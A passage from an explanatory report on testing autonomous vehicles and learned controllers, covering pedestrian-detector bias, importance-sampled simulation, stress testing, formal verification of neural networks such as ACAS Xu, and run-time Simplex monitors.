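The gap for children barely changed between versions and is far too large to be chance, but the skin-tone gap almost disappeared. Even in the first version, the skin-tone gap came from just two detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet, which missed dark-skinned people about 30 percentage points more often. The average gap for the other six was 0.24 points. King's College London's announcement, *driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker skinned pedestrians say scientists*, described the first version, so anyone who relies on it will overestimate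 the evidence on skin tone.

In the revised version, the gap for children widened from 22.45 points during the day to 25.48 at night. That increase could be due to chance, because one of the main night-time datasets contained only 68 children.

Children are harder to detect partly because they look smaller in the image. Suppose a detector can recognise a person only above a certain image height, and it can detect an adult 1.7 metres tall from up to 40 metres away. It could then detect a child 1.1 metres tall only from about 26 metres. With the reaction time and braking used earlier, a car at 60 km/h needs 28 metres to stop, so it could stop in time for the adult but not for the child. At 50 km/h it needs 21 metres and could stop for both. Slowing down near schools can therefore make up for some of the detector's shorter range for children.

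More accurate detectors do not necessarily close the gap. In the first version, Faster R-CNN missed only 6.92% of adults but 28.26% of children, about four times the rate.

Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, cite other work in which detectors missed children 1.3 to 1.4 times as often as adults. Li and colleagues also found that detectors missed children more often, though their revised figures give a ratio of about 1.8. Khoshkdahan and colleagues studied posture and did not repeat the tests for age or skin tone. In about 195,000 images of pedestrians from 31 European cities, detectors were worse at spotting people seen from the side. This matters because someone crossing in front of a car is usually side-on.

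Newer models that answer questions about driving scenes show less consistent patterns. In *AutoTrust* (2024), general-purpose models were about 5 to 10% more accurate on questions about younger pedestrians than on questions about older pedestrians, while models adapted for driving were more accurate on questions about older pedestrians.

None of these tests measured a commercial car. An earlier study of skin tone, *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (2019), also tested only components of research-grade detectors. Li and colleagues tested single photographs and counted a person as missed if the detector's box overlapped them too little. A real car captures the same person in many frames, and Waymo's cars do not rely on cameras alone. But a child who is too small to detect in one frame will probably be too small in the next, so the extra frames may help less than their number suggests.

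### Written weights or learned habits

An engineer can calculate when a written cost function will switch from one path to another, and a regulator can challenge the weights, but someone must first agree to state them. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money, and point out that the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million in 2020. At that value, avoiding a one-in-10-million chance of killing a cyclist is worth $1.16. If an hour of the passenger's time is worth $20, the car should wait behind the cyclist for up to about three and a half minutes. Many people would object to the method, and others would accept it but dispute both dollar values. A company might also reasonably fear that these values would be cited in court after a crash.

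Learning avoids that argument, but the amount of room the car leaves the cyclist still reflects a trade-off. Testers have to infer that trade-off from the car's behaviour, and they can miss a bias they did not think to look for. Systems with written weights need such tests too. The Munich planner depends on a neural network for its probabilities and on a detector for its list of people, and errors in either could put cyclists at greater risk even if the written weights stay the same.

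A driving system can protect some groups more than others and still be safer for everyone than human drivers. Waymo's largely learned system has had far fewer injury crashes with both pedestrians and cyclists than would be expected of human drivers, even if the two groups have not benefited equally.

Waymo's crash counts for each group are among the most useful things a company discloses, but they don't show the weights or detection rates behind those outcomes. Waymo describes its training in general terms, and Mobileye has published its formulas for safe distances. The researchers quoted by King's College London wanted manufacturers to explain how they train their pedestrian detectors and how well these perform before the cars reach the streets. Academic researchers are not always more open. Only one of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely described its reward and training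 set-up in full, and they had to ask the researchers behind the other nine for the missing details.

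## Simulation: making rare dangerous events frequent enough to test

Emergencies involving cyclists are rare on real roads, so a tester may wait a long time to see how a self-driving car handles one. A simulator can produce the same emergency thousands of times a day without hurting anyone. But a car that faces an emergency on every simulated trip will crash far more often than it would in ordinary traffic, so the tester must correct for the extra emergencies before using the simulated crash rate to estimate the real one.

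### Importance sampling

Suppose a car crashes on one trip in a million. Measuring that rate to within about 10% requires about 100 crashes, because a count of 100 typically varies by about 10. Observing that many crashes would take about 100 million ordinary trips.

Suppose also that the car crashes only when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van. A pedestrian does this on one trip in 10,000, and the car then fails to stop one time in 100. A tester can make the pedestrian step out on every simulated trip, which raises the crash rate to one in 100, so 10,000 trips are enough to produce 100 crashes. Because the pedestrian steps out 10,000 times as often as in real traffic, each crash counts as 1/10,000 of a crash. The estimated rate is 100 × (1/10,000) / 10,000, which is again one in a million.

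Statisticians call this importance sampling. In general, the estimate after n trips is

P(crash) ≈ (1/n) × Σ p(x)/q(x)

where the sum covers the trips that ended in a crash, p(x) is the probability of trip x in ordinary traffic and q(x) is its probability in the test. The estimate is correct on average if every trip that could end in a crash in ordinary traffic also has some chance of appearing in the test.

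The ratio p/q is the crash's weight. A trip consists of many moves by many vehicles, and its weight is the product of the ratios for all those moves. Doubling the probability of 20 moves cuts the weight to about one millionth. A few crashes with unusually large weights can then dominate the estimate and make it unreliable, so testers try to change as few moves as possible.

### Traffic that becomes dangerous at chosen moments

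In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, published in Nature in 2023, Feng, Sun and colleagues trained simulated traffic to create dangerous situations more often. They built a traffic model from driving recordings collected by the University of Michigan. Every tenth of a second, each simulated car changes lanes or picks one of 31 accelerations, with probabilities that match the recordings. The researchers kept those probabilities for most cars at most moments. A neural network intervened only when a crash was possible within about a second, setting the probability that one car would make a particular dangerous move, such as cutting in.

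To get round the curse of rarity, Feng and colleagues deleted the uncritical moments from the training data and joined up the rest. In a preliminary experiment, they trained a network simply to cause crashes and deleted 99.3% of the time steps. The network learned to do this from the remaining 0.7%, while one trained on all the data made no progress.

To measure a crash rate, the researchers gave the network a reward of zero for a safe trip and a penalty for a crash, which grew with the crash's weight. A large weight means that the test produces such crashes too rarely compared with ordinary traffic, so the network learns to produce them more often. A network trained only to cause as many crashes as possible would measure the crash rate poorly, since it could keep repeating the easiest ones. During training, a separate fixed rule controlled the traffic and chose the dangerous move 1% of the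 time. When the network controlled the traffic during its own training, the estimated crash rate was too low.

On a simulated two-lane highway, the driving software under test crashed on about one in 6.3 million 400-metre trips in ordinary traffic and about one in 310 in the trained traffic. After weighting, the two rates agreed. Estimating the crash rate to within 30% took 190 million trips in ordinary traffic but only 91,000 in the trained traffic, about 2,100 times fewer. Those 91,000 trips included about 290 crashes. If all crashes had had the same weight, about 30 would have given the same precision, and the test would have needed roughly a tenth as many trips.

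To check the method, the researchers also ran 234 million ordinary trips. At the measured rate, these contained only about 37 crashes. That is enough to roughly confirm the overall rate, but not the rate of each type of crash.

### A real car among simulated ones

Feng and colleagues then tested a real Lincoln on two tracks in Michigan, a highway loop and a set of city streets. The car ran Autoware, an open-source driving system, and the surrounding traffic was simulated. They needed 156 tests on the highway track and 117 on the city track to estimate the crash rate to within 30%. They calculated that ordinary simulated traffic would have required more than 20 million tests on each track, which gives the reported speed-up of 10⁵. The speed-ups in pure simulation were around 10³.

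The track result is weaker evidence about real driving than the speed-up suggests. The researchers simplified the traffic model to keep the number of tests manageable. The simulator also sent the virtual cars' positions to the Lincoln by radio, so the car did not have to detect them, and a conventional planning algorithm chose its path. The experiment shows that researchers can measure a very low crash rate with relatively little testing, but it did not test learned perception or a learned planner.

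### What the traffic model leaves out

Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that on average they match what the same traffic model would give without the added dangerous events, so errors in the model make the estimates wrong too.

In the pedestrian example, the weight depends on the figure of one trip in 10,000. If pedestrians actually step out once in 2,000 trips, the car will crash five times as often as the test predicts. If the figure comes from five sightings in 50,000 recorded trips, the true frequency could, by chance alone, be anywhere from about 0.3 to 2.3 in 10,000. More simulation does not reduce that uncertainty. The method still helps a great deal, because developers have to count pedestrians stepping out instead of crashes, which are 100 times rarer in this example.

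An event missing from the model is worse, because it adds nothing to the estimate however many trips the tester runs. A simulator without school buses will never show a car passing one illegally. The traffic in the Nature paper included only other moving vehicles, and Feng and colleagues left weather and other conditions for later work.

Some newer models include human mistakes. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), each simulated driver has some chance of overlooking another vehicle, a traffic light or a sign for a while. The researchers set these probabilities so that the simulated crashes matched Michigan's crash records in rate, type and location. This is a better basis for the weights, though records of human crashes can't show how people will react to a driverless car that behaves oddly.

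Crash rates from a simulator can also be hard to interpret. In *TeraSim* (2025), Autoware's planner crashed once every 240 simulated miles, about 2,000 times the human rate, even though it received perfect information about its surroundings. Without road tests for comparison, we can't tell how much of that rate is due to the planner and how much to the simulated drivers.

### Searching for the likeliest failure

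To fix a car, engineers need to know how it fails, but they may not need its crash rate. Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely path to a failure. A program trained by reinforcement learning controls the disturbances in a simulation, such as sensor noise or a pedestrian's steps. It loses points for improbable disturbances, in proportion to the logarithm of their probability, and loses many more if the run ends without a failure. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so the run with the best score is the most probable sequence that ends in a failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) demonstrated the method on a prototype system for preventing aircraft collisions, and *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) later applied it to cars.

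Knowing a car's most likely failure is not enough to work out how often it fails. Suppose one car can fail in only one way, with a probability of one in a million, and another can fail in 1,000 ways, each with a probability of one in 10 million. The search would find a more likely failure in the first car, but the second would fail 100 times as often.

Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, reported that the search tended to find crashes no driver could have avoided and to keep returning to the same types. They found a wider range of failures by building knowledge about driving into the reward. According to Do, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SPHINX*, newer scene generators that are rewarded for causing failures may also settle on a narrow range of dangers or exploit quirks of the simulator. A car that passes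 thousands of such scenes may therefore have been tested on only a few kinds of danger.

Lee also described a version that looks for failures that one system has and another does not, which would suit testing software updates. Waymo's August 2025 release made its cars drive away from stopped school buses. Comparing it with the previous release might have exposed the change, but only if the simulator included school buses.

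### Replaying fatal human crashes

Testers can start from real crashes instead of inventing dangerous situations. *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) began with every fatal crash in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. An outside engineering firm reconstructed the crashes, mostly from police material, without knowing who would use the results. The researchers, all at Waymo, kept the 72 crashes that matched the conditions its cars drove in, and replaced one driver at a time with Waymo's software.

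| Driver replaced by Waymo's software | Simulations | Crash avoided | Less severe | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one whose unexpected action started the conflict | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| The one who had to react | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

The perfect score in the first row is less impressive than it looks, because software that obeys speed limits and traffic lights will not repeat the mistakes of people who ignored them. In all three unchanged crashes, another driver hit the car from behind. Waymo's crash record on the road has since shown the same weakness.

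Many of the original drivers were impaired, so a fairer comparison is with a sober, attentive driver. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2022), by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, models such a driver. The modelled driver's reaction time depends on how quickly the danger becomes apparent. The driver then brakes, reaching full force in about 0.3 seconds, and may also swerve.

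Excluding the three rear-end crashes, Waymo's software had to react to another driver in 36 simulations, and in 20 of them it avoided a crash without an emergency manoeuvre. In the other 16, it prevented 12 crashes, while the model of an attentive driver prevented 10. Waymo's software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, compared with 84% for the model. A difference of two crashes is small, but Waymo's software also had the lower injury risk in all six crashes that the model failed to prevent. It did better mainly because it reacted earlier.

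The model took over from Waymo's software as each conflict began, at the same speed and position. The comparison therefore measures only emergency reactions, not whether an attentive person would have got into the same 16 conflicts. Both studies also cover only crashes that human drivers had, so they could not have revealed a failure like Cruise's, where a car dragged a woman while pulling over. Scanlon and colleagues warned in 2021 that their results were not a comprehensive estimate of safety, partly because they simulated only one outcome for each case.

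### Scenes from learned world models

Developers now also generate dangerous scenes with world models, neural networks that predict what a car's sensors would record as it drives. Waymo (2026) announced one in February, built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. It produces camera images and lidar data. Engineers can change the car's actions, the road layout and other road users, or describe a scene in words. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant and a vehicle with badly loaded furniture on its roof, much like Pratt's mattress. The model can also turn ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what a Waymo car's sensors would detect. TTNews reports that Wayve also has a world model.

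These scenes can show whether a car copes with an elephant, but they do not give a crash rate, because nobody knows how often a car will meet one. Genie 3 learned from very many videos, so it is probably best at simulating dangers that people often film. Waymo's announcement did not include figures for how closely its cars' behaviour in generated scenes matches their behaviour on the road.

Generated scenes can also contain errors that change the test result. If a pedestrian vanishes halfway across the road, for example, the car may pass a test it should have failed. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (Zeng and Dong, 2026) describes models that drift over long sequences or hallucinate, and notes that better-looking images do not necessarily lead to safer driving.

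The main alternative is to rebuild a recorded street in three dimensions. This keeps objects in place, but the images get worse as the car moves away from the recorded route. In *AETHER*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how well UniAD, the 2023 driving model, detected objects in rebuilt images. Its score was 0.380 on real images, 0.265 on rebuilt images from the same positions and 0.242 on rebuilt images from three metres to the side. AETHER had the best scores of the seven rendering methods compared, but UniAD still did worse than on real images, so a tester who sees it miss a cyclist in simulation can't be sure that it would have missed her on the street. Li, Zhao and colleagues therefore flag the moments when a car has moved too far from the recorded route for the images to be reliable.

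They also found that replaying recorded traffic inflates the collision rate but undercounts the collisions that the tested car causes. A recorded driver can't brake when the tested car slows down where the original car did not.

### Do simulated failures predict real ones?

The most direct evidence of how well simulation predicts real behaviour comes from repeating simulated tests with a real car. For *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) built a digital copy of a Californian test track and simulated a car turning right as a pedestrian hesitated in the road. They then repeated selected cases on the track with a dummy. In cases that had been unsafe in simulation, the real car behaved unsafely in five of eight runs, hitting the dummy once. In cases that had been safe, it behaved safely in 93.3% of runs.

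Those results suggest that simulation is useful for finding problems, although with only eight runs, the true share of simulated failures that would also occur on the track could be anywhere from about 25% to 91%. Simulation looks less useful for estimating a failure rate. Suppose 100 of 10,000 simulated situations are unsafe. At the same rates, about 63 of those would be unsafe on the track, but so would about 660 of the 9,900 that looked safe. The real numbers could be very different because the researchers chose their cases deliberately, but when failures are rare, a simulator can miss more of them than it finds even if only a small share of the situations that look safe are unsafe.

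Simulation can predict ordinary driving much more closely. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, compared real drives with simulations of the same scenes, using two measures: the distance to the nearest vehicle and how well the car kept to the centre of its lane. The correlation was above 0.9 for both, where 1 is a perfect match. They then used extra simulations to correct for the luck of which scenes the real car had met. If ρ is the correlation, n the number of paired scenes and k the number of extra simulations, this multiplies the variance of the real-world estimate by

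1 − ρ² × k/(n + k)

At intersections, 138 real drives and 781 extra simulations gave as precise an estimate of the average distance as 807 real drives would have.

For a four-legged robot, the correlation between simulated and real errors in following speed commands was only 0.07, so simulation reduced the variance by less than half a per cent. Luo and colleagues raised the correlation to 0.62 by training a network to predict the real error from the simulated one and the command. In both experiments they measured average performance, and they warn that averages may miss safety-critical failures. For example, a simulator may reproduce the gaps between cars accurately in normal traffic but not just before a crash.

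How realistic a simulator must be depends on what it is testing. Practitioners interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) said that a simulator good enough for testing planning may be unsuitable for testing perception, because shadows, reflections and sensor behaviour are hard to reproduce. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) found that mixed reality, which combines a physical vehicle with simulated surroundings, reproduced real failures better than simulation alone.

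Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, concluded that neither testing selected scenarios nor counting miles driven is always better. Large fleets now make it possible to check one method against the other. Waymo could publish a predicted injury-crash rate for a new software version and then compare it with the actual rate. At 4 million miles a week and 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, its fleet would have about 100 such crashes in nine months, enough to measure the rate to within about 10%. Frequent software updates would complicate the comparison.

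## Mathematical proof: verifying a trained neural network

A simulator shows how a car behaves only in the situations that someone runs, whereas formal verification covers every input in a stated range. An engineer chooses a set of inputs X and a set of permitted outputs Y, and a program tries to prove that the network's output lies in Y for every input in X. For a network that controls a car's brakes, X could be every distance to a pedestrian below 21 metres at a speed of 50 km/h, and Y could be every braking force above a chosen minimum. If this is false, the program may find a counterexample, an input in X that produces an output outside Y.

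### Two neurons that cancel out

Most verification tools can handle networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU computes max(0, x), so it leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Consider a network whose input x lies between −1 and 1. It has two ReLUs, both of which receive x, and it subtracts one from the other:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x)

The difference y is always 0, but a program that works through the network one neuron at a time may fail to show this. Each ReLU's output lies between 0 and 1. If the program keeps only those two intervals, the range it computes for y runs from 0 − 1 = −1 to 1 − 0 = 1. This range is correct but far too loose, because it allows the two ReLUs to have different values even though they receive the same x.

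Cutting the range of x into 20 pieces, each 0.1 wide, narrows the result to between −0.1 and 0.1. But cutting each input's range into 20 pieces in a network with five inputs would produce 3.2 million boxes, and a network that processes images has thousands of inputs.

Splitting the problem at x = 0 and keeping the formulas works better. When x is positive, both ReLUs output x, and x − x = 0. When x is negative, both output 0, so the difference is again 0. These two cases prove that the exact answer is 0. The program needs both the split and the formulas, because intervals alone would still give −1 to 1 on the positive half.

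Modern tools first try something between these two methods. For x between −1 and 1, a ReLU's output never rises above the line (x + 1)/2 and never falls below the line αx, where α can be any number from 0 to 1. Therefore

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − αx

With α = 1/2, the right-hand side is 1/2 for every x, so y is at most 1/2. By the same argument y is at least −1/2, so the range has halved without any splitting. Bound propagation carries such lines through a network layer by layer, and a tool can adjust the slopes to tighten the bounds. If the engineer only needs y to stay between −0.6 and 0.6, the proof is finished. If the limits are −0.1 and 0.1, the tool uses a method called branch and bound, which splits a ReLU into its two cases and calculates the bounds again for each.

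Each split can double the number of cases, so a network with n ReLUs may have up to 2ⁿ cases to check, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 ReLUs. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that the problem is NP-complete by showing how to turn any logic puzzle of a standard type into a question about a ReLU network. Running the network on a proposed counterexample is a quick way to check it, but every known method for finding one or ruling one out can take exponentially long in the worst case. Most practical problems are much easier. In the *Reluplex* experiments, splitting about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough for the bounds to settle the rest.

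### Proofs about an aircraft system

Katz and colleagues' program, also called Reluplex, extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear inequalities. It treats each ReLU's input and output as separate variables, temporarily allows their values to violate the ReLU function, and corrects these violations one at a time. It splits a ReLU into two cases only after correcting it five times.

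Reluplex was tested on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The original design looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about storage on certified aircraft computers. Its developers trained 45 networks to replace the table, and together these take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs and receives five numbers: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, and the speed of each aircraft. The network scores five pieces of advice: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict", which means no turn is necessary. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. It switches between networks according to its previous advice and the time left before the aircraft reach the same altitude.

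One property is that the network must never output "clear of conflict" when an intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead and flying almost directly towards the aircraft, with both travelling faster than about 650 mph. Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks to which the property applied, in just under eight hours in total.

Katz and colleagues checked 171 combinations of a network and a property. Reluplex proved 130, found counterexamples to 36 and ran out of time on five. One counterexample exposed a real fault. When the vertical separation was large and the previous advice was a weak left turn, the network should have either repeated that advice or reported no conflict, but for one input it did neither. The lookup table gave a different answer for that input. Signs of the discrepancy had already appeared in simulations, and the developers planned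 to retrain the network.

The other 35 counterexamples all broke the property that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scoring advice when the intruder is distant and much slower. The researchers later decided that the property was mistaken and the behaviour acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice.

Even when a network is proven to have a property, that may be little evidence that it prevents collisions. In the head-on example, the two aircraft would close a gap of 1,800 feet in less than a second. ACAS Xu's strongest turn is 3 degrees per second, which would move the aircraft sideways by only about 20 feet in that time. If the two aircraft were at the same altitude, the network would give the right advice much too late. The proof is a useful check that the network has learned something sensible, but the aircraft's safety depends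 on the advice it received many seconds earlier.

### Proofs about the network and the aircraft together

To prove that the aircraft avoid each other, a program has to follow a loop in which the network gives advice, the aircraft turns, and the network receives a new set of numbers. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed this loop for the same 45 networks. They made the task as easy for the system as they reasonably could by assuming that the sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed advice instantly, and the intruder flew in a straight line at constant speed. If the system can't avoid collisions under these conditions, it can't guarantee safety in harder ones.

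Their method starts from the collision and works backwards:

1. Divide all the ways in which the aircraft could come within 500 feet of each other at the same altitude into small groups of positions, headings and speeds. The first attempt used about 1.27 million groups.
2. For each group, calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier for each possible turn.
3. Run the network on those earlier positions and keep only the ones where it would really have advised that turn.
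4. Repeat until no earlier positions remain, which proves the group unreachable, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (18.5 km) apart, outside the system's range. In the second case, there is a route from a normal start to a near-collision.

Step 3 would be impossible with infinitely many positions, so Bak and Tran rounded the network's inputs to a grid. The program only has to run the network on each grid point, so the network's size and internal design no longer matter much. When the program found a route to a near-collision, they replayed it on the original networks without rounding the inputs.

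The search usually found a genuine near-collision in under a minute. In one, the system advised a turn as soon as a fast intruder came within range, but the aircraft was too slow to get clear. A longer range might have prevented that. In another, the aircraft was already moving out of the path of an intruder catching up from behind, but the system turned the aircraft back into that path.

A third near-collision, after 159 seconds of flight, probably resulted from how the networks receive the intruder's direction, as an angle between −180 and 180 degrees. Those two values both mean straight behind, but they are as far apart as two inputs can be. A few seconds before the near-collision, the angle jumped from one end of the scale to the other. The advice changed from a weak left turn to a strong right one, though each piece of advice might have passed a check on its own.

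Bak and Tran also proved a limited version of the system safe. If the system rounds its inputs to the grid and the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, the aircraft is never within 500 feet of a straight-flying intruder at any of the one-second checks. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. The proof does not apply to the original networks, although a manufacturer could install the rounded version. At speeds of 950 to 1,000 feet per second, even the original system had a near-collision.

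Random simulation would have made the system look safer. With the aircraft at the same altitude, 1.5 million simulated encounters produced an average of 17 near-collisions, or about one in 88,000. In 150 million such simulations, none of the near-collisions involved an aircraft flying faster than 452 feet per second, whereas the backward search found one at 882. However, the search can't measure how often such an encounter would happen in real airspace. A system could prevent far more collisions than it causes and still fail this kind of proof. Bak and Tran point out that the usual measure, which compares collision numbers with and without the system, can hide the collisions it causes.

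### What the tools can do now

Verification tools have become much faster since 2017. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the latest annual contest. The main track had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property to check and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. It uses the adjustable lines and splits described above and does many of the calculations at once on graphics processors.

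The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved only 56 fewer than the winner and gave no wrong answers in the main track. Bak and a colleague at Stony Brook University made it in two months with an AI programming tool, Claude Code.

ACAS Xu is now easy to verify. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026 three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within a limit of 116 seconds per problem, many of them in about two seconds. This speed matters for software updates because retraining a network invalidates the old proofs. A developer could repeat these 186 checks in at most six hours, while a fleet would need months or years to drive its miles again.

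The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on some of the problems closest to robotics and driving.

| Network | Property to prove | Problems | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Gives suitable advice | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Quadrotor (drone) controller | Keeps the drone stable | 80 | 68 | 12 |
| Cruise control | Various | 50 | 34 | 16 |
| Simplified object detector | Still finds the object after small pixel changes | 72 | 66 | 0 |
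| Small vision transformers | Same label after each pixel changes by up to 1/255 | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| Indoor object classifiers | Same label after a tiny camera movement | 100 | 93 | 6 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | Same label after small pixel changes | 45 | 0 | 36 |

α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of the largest network in the contest, an image classifier with 138 million adjustable numbers. Some of these properties allowed only a single pixel to change. No tool proved any property of the much smaller traffic-sign classifiers, even though two of the three recognise more than 95% of German signs correctly. A network's size is a poor guide to how much a proof covers, because almost any network is easier to verify if the allowed change to the image is small enough.

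The control problems are more relevant to robots, but they all use mathematical models of the machine. In the quadrotor problem, a small network models the drone's physics, and only in two dimensions. A proof of stability therefore applies to a real drone only to the extent that the network matches how the drone flies.

In another group of problems, a proof about one step can cover unlimited time. The tool has to prove that a certain set contains only safe states, and that from any state in the set, the controller's next step leads to a state that is also in the set. If the proof succeeds, a machine that starts in the set stays there forever, provided it moves as the model predicts. α,β-CROWN solved all 12 of these problems, proving six and refuting six. The problems describe the machine's state with only two to six numbers. Describing a car in traffic takes far more, including some for what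 other people will do.

### Can anyone trust the proofs?

A verification tool can itself have bugs. In the main track, Ladner and colleagues recorded one incorrect result for α,β-CROWN, 94 for the fourth-placed NeuralSAT and 58 for nnenum. These counts include both false proofs and counterexamples that failed a check.

False proofs are harder to catch, since the organisers usually don't know the right answer and can reject a proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN, although ACT came tenth overall. ACT may use a better method for that type of network, but a faulty tool could also have reported 200 proofs without a penalty, because the designers of those problems had removed most images with known counterexamples.

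Rounding causes another difficulty, because the mathematics usually assumes exact numbers and computers round them. In the cruise-control problems, α,β-CROWN reported 34 proofs and two other tools each reported 17 counterexamples. There were only 50 problems, so at least one received both a proof and a counterexample. The judges penalised nobody, probably because the competition accepts a counterexample that misses the required output by up to 0.0001 but doesn't count it as refuting another tool's proof. Engineers can avoid most such disputes by requiring a slightly stronger property than the machine needs. The organisers hope eventually to require tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

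### What "stop for pedestrians" means in pixels

Engineers could write down the dangerous situations for ACAS Xu because its networks receive distances, angles and speeds. A camera network receives pixels, and the contest's largest image classifier takes 150,528 numbers per picture. Nobody has a formula for which combinations of those numbers show a pedestrian. If one existed, the car would not need a trained network to find pedestrians. Engineers therefore can't define the set X for the rule "stop for pedestrians", so even a tool with unlimited computing power couldn't verify that a network follows it.

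Researchers usually prove local robustness, which means that the network gives the same answer for a sample image and for every image in which no pixel differs from it by more than ε. This rules out some failures, including those caused by certain kinds of sensor noise. It is much weaker than proving that a car stops for pedestrians, because it uses the network's own answer as the standard. If a detector misses a wheelchair user at dusk, a robustness proof for that image shows that it would also miss her in every image within ε. Researchers can leave out images that the network gets wrong, but then their proofs cover only images close to those it gets right, and a rare situation may have no sample image at all.

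The permitted changes are also tiny compared with those on a street. In the vision-transformer problems, each pixel could change by 1/255, which is one brightness step in an ordinary digital image. In the indoor classifier problems, typical camera movements were a hundredth of a millimetre or a quarter of a thousandth of a degree. A car at 50 km/h travels a hundredth of a millimetre in less than a millionth of a second. It would take about 50,000 such proofs to cover one metre of the car's approach to one pedestrian.

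Another approach is to train a second network to generate the images. One set of problems in the contest uses a generator that draws a road scene with a vehicle at a chosen distance, while four other inputs vary the surroundings. The engineer can then state the property in metres, requiring the estimated distance to be nearly right for every distance in a small range and every setting of the other inputs within set limits. α,β-CROWN solved 20 of these 21 problems, proving the property in eight and finding counterexamples in 12. It also solved all 60 problems in a similar set, where a generator supplied camera views to a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway.

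This lets an engineer understand what the proof means, but the proof covers only images that the generator can produce. The generated road scenes are at most 64 pixels wide. If the generator never learned to produce images of a person pushing a bicycle, the proof does not cover that case.

Proof could also help to expose hidden trade-offs between people. Katz and colleagues described how to compare the outputs of two copies of a network for related inputs. A developer could give both copies of a planner the same scene, but with a walking pedestrian in one and a wheelchair user in the other, and try to prove that the car always brakes at least as hard for the wheelchair user. A proof would cover every combination of speed and distance, including any that a test might miss. Katz and colleagues could prove their own two-copy property only for small networks. The format the competition introduced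 in 2026 can describe properties involving several networks, which should make such checks easier to set up.

### End-to-end driving

None of these results comes close to proving that a complete driving system is safe. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* found that formal verification of end-to-end driving models is much less developed than benchmark testing. Most published work reports better scores or fewer simulated collisions, and offers no guarantee. The survey covers public research, so companies may have done more than they have published. But they would have the same difficulty verifying a network that has a huge number of inputs and no exact definition of what it should do with them.

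Verification is more realistic for a learned planner that receives a short list of positions and speeds. Its engineers could state in metres and seconds when it must brake, much as researchers did for ACAS Xu. The proof would still depend on the detector including the pedestrian in the list, at the right position. The planner may also be too large to verify, so some engineers prefer to verify a simpler checker that can overrule it.

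## Run-time limits: checking each action before the robot takes it

Engineers don't have to prove that a learned controller is safe if a simpler component checks each of its actions and can overrule it. In May 2016 such a component probably saved the life of a student pilot in an F-16. He had passed out in a tight turn, and his aircraft fell about 9,000 feet in less than ten seconds. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) reports that onboard software detected that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, rolled its wings level and pulled up. The software overruled a human pilot, but it could have overruled a neural network in the same way.

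### A backup that can take over

Engineers call this arrangement the Simplex architecture. An advanced controller normally runs the machine, a simple backup controller can bring it to safety, and a monitor chooses between them. They repeat the same steps many times a second:

1. The advanced controller proposes an action.
2. The monitor predicts where the machine would be a moment later if it took that action.
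3. The monitor checks whether the backup could still keep the machine safe from there.
4. If it could, the machine takes the proposed action. Otherwise the backup takes over.

Suppose a person is standing 26 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, and the learned controller keeps proposing to hold that speed. With the half-second delay and braking force assumed earlier, the car needs 20.8 metres to stop. The monitor checks ten times a second, so the car covers 1.4 metres between checks. The monitor accepts the first three proposals, which leave the person 21.8 metres away, and rejects the fourth, which would leave 20.4 metres. The car then brakes and stops about a metre short of the person.

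The backup is always available because the monitor never accepts an action that would rule it out. Checking only for a collision at the next step would not be enough. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 mph, which has not crashed yet but can no longer avoid hitting the wall.

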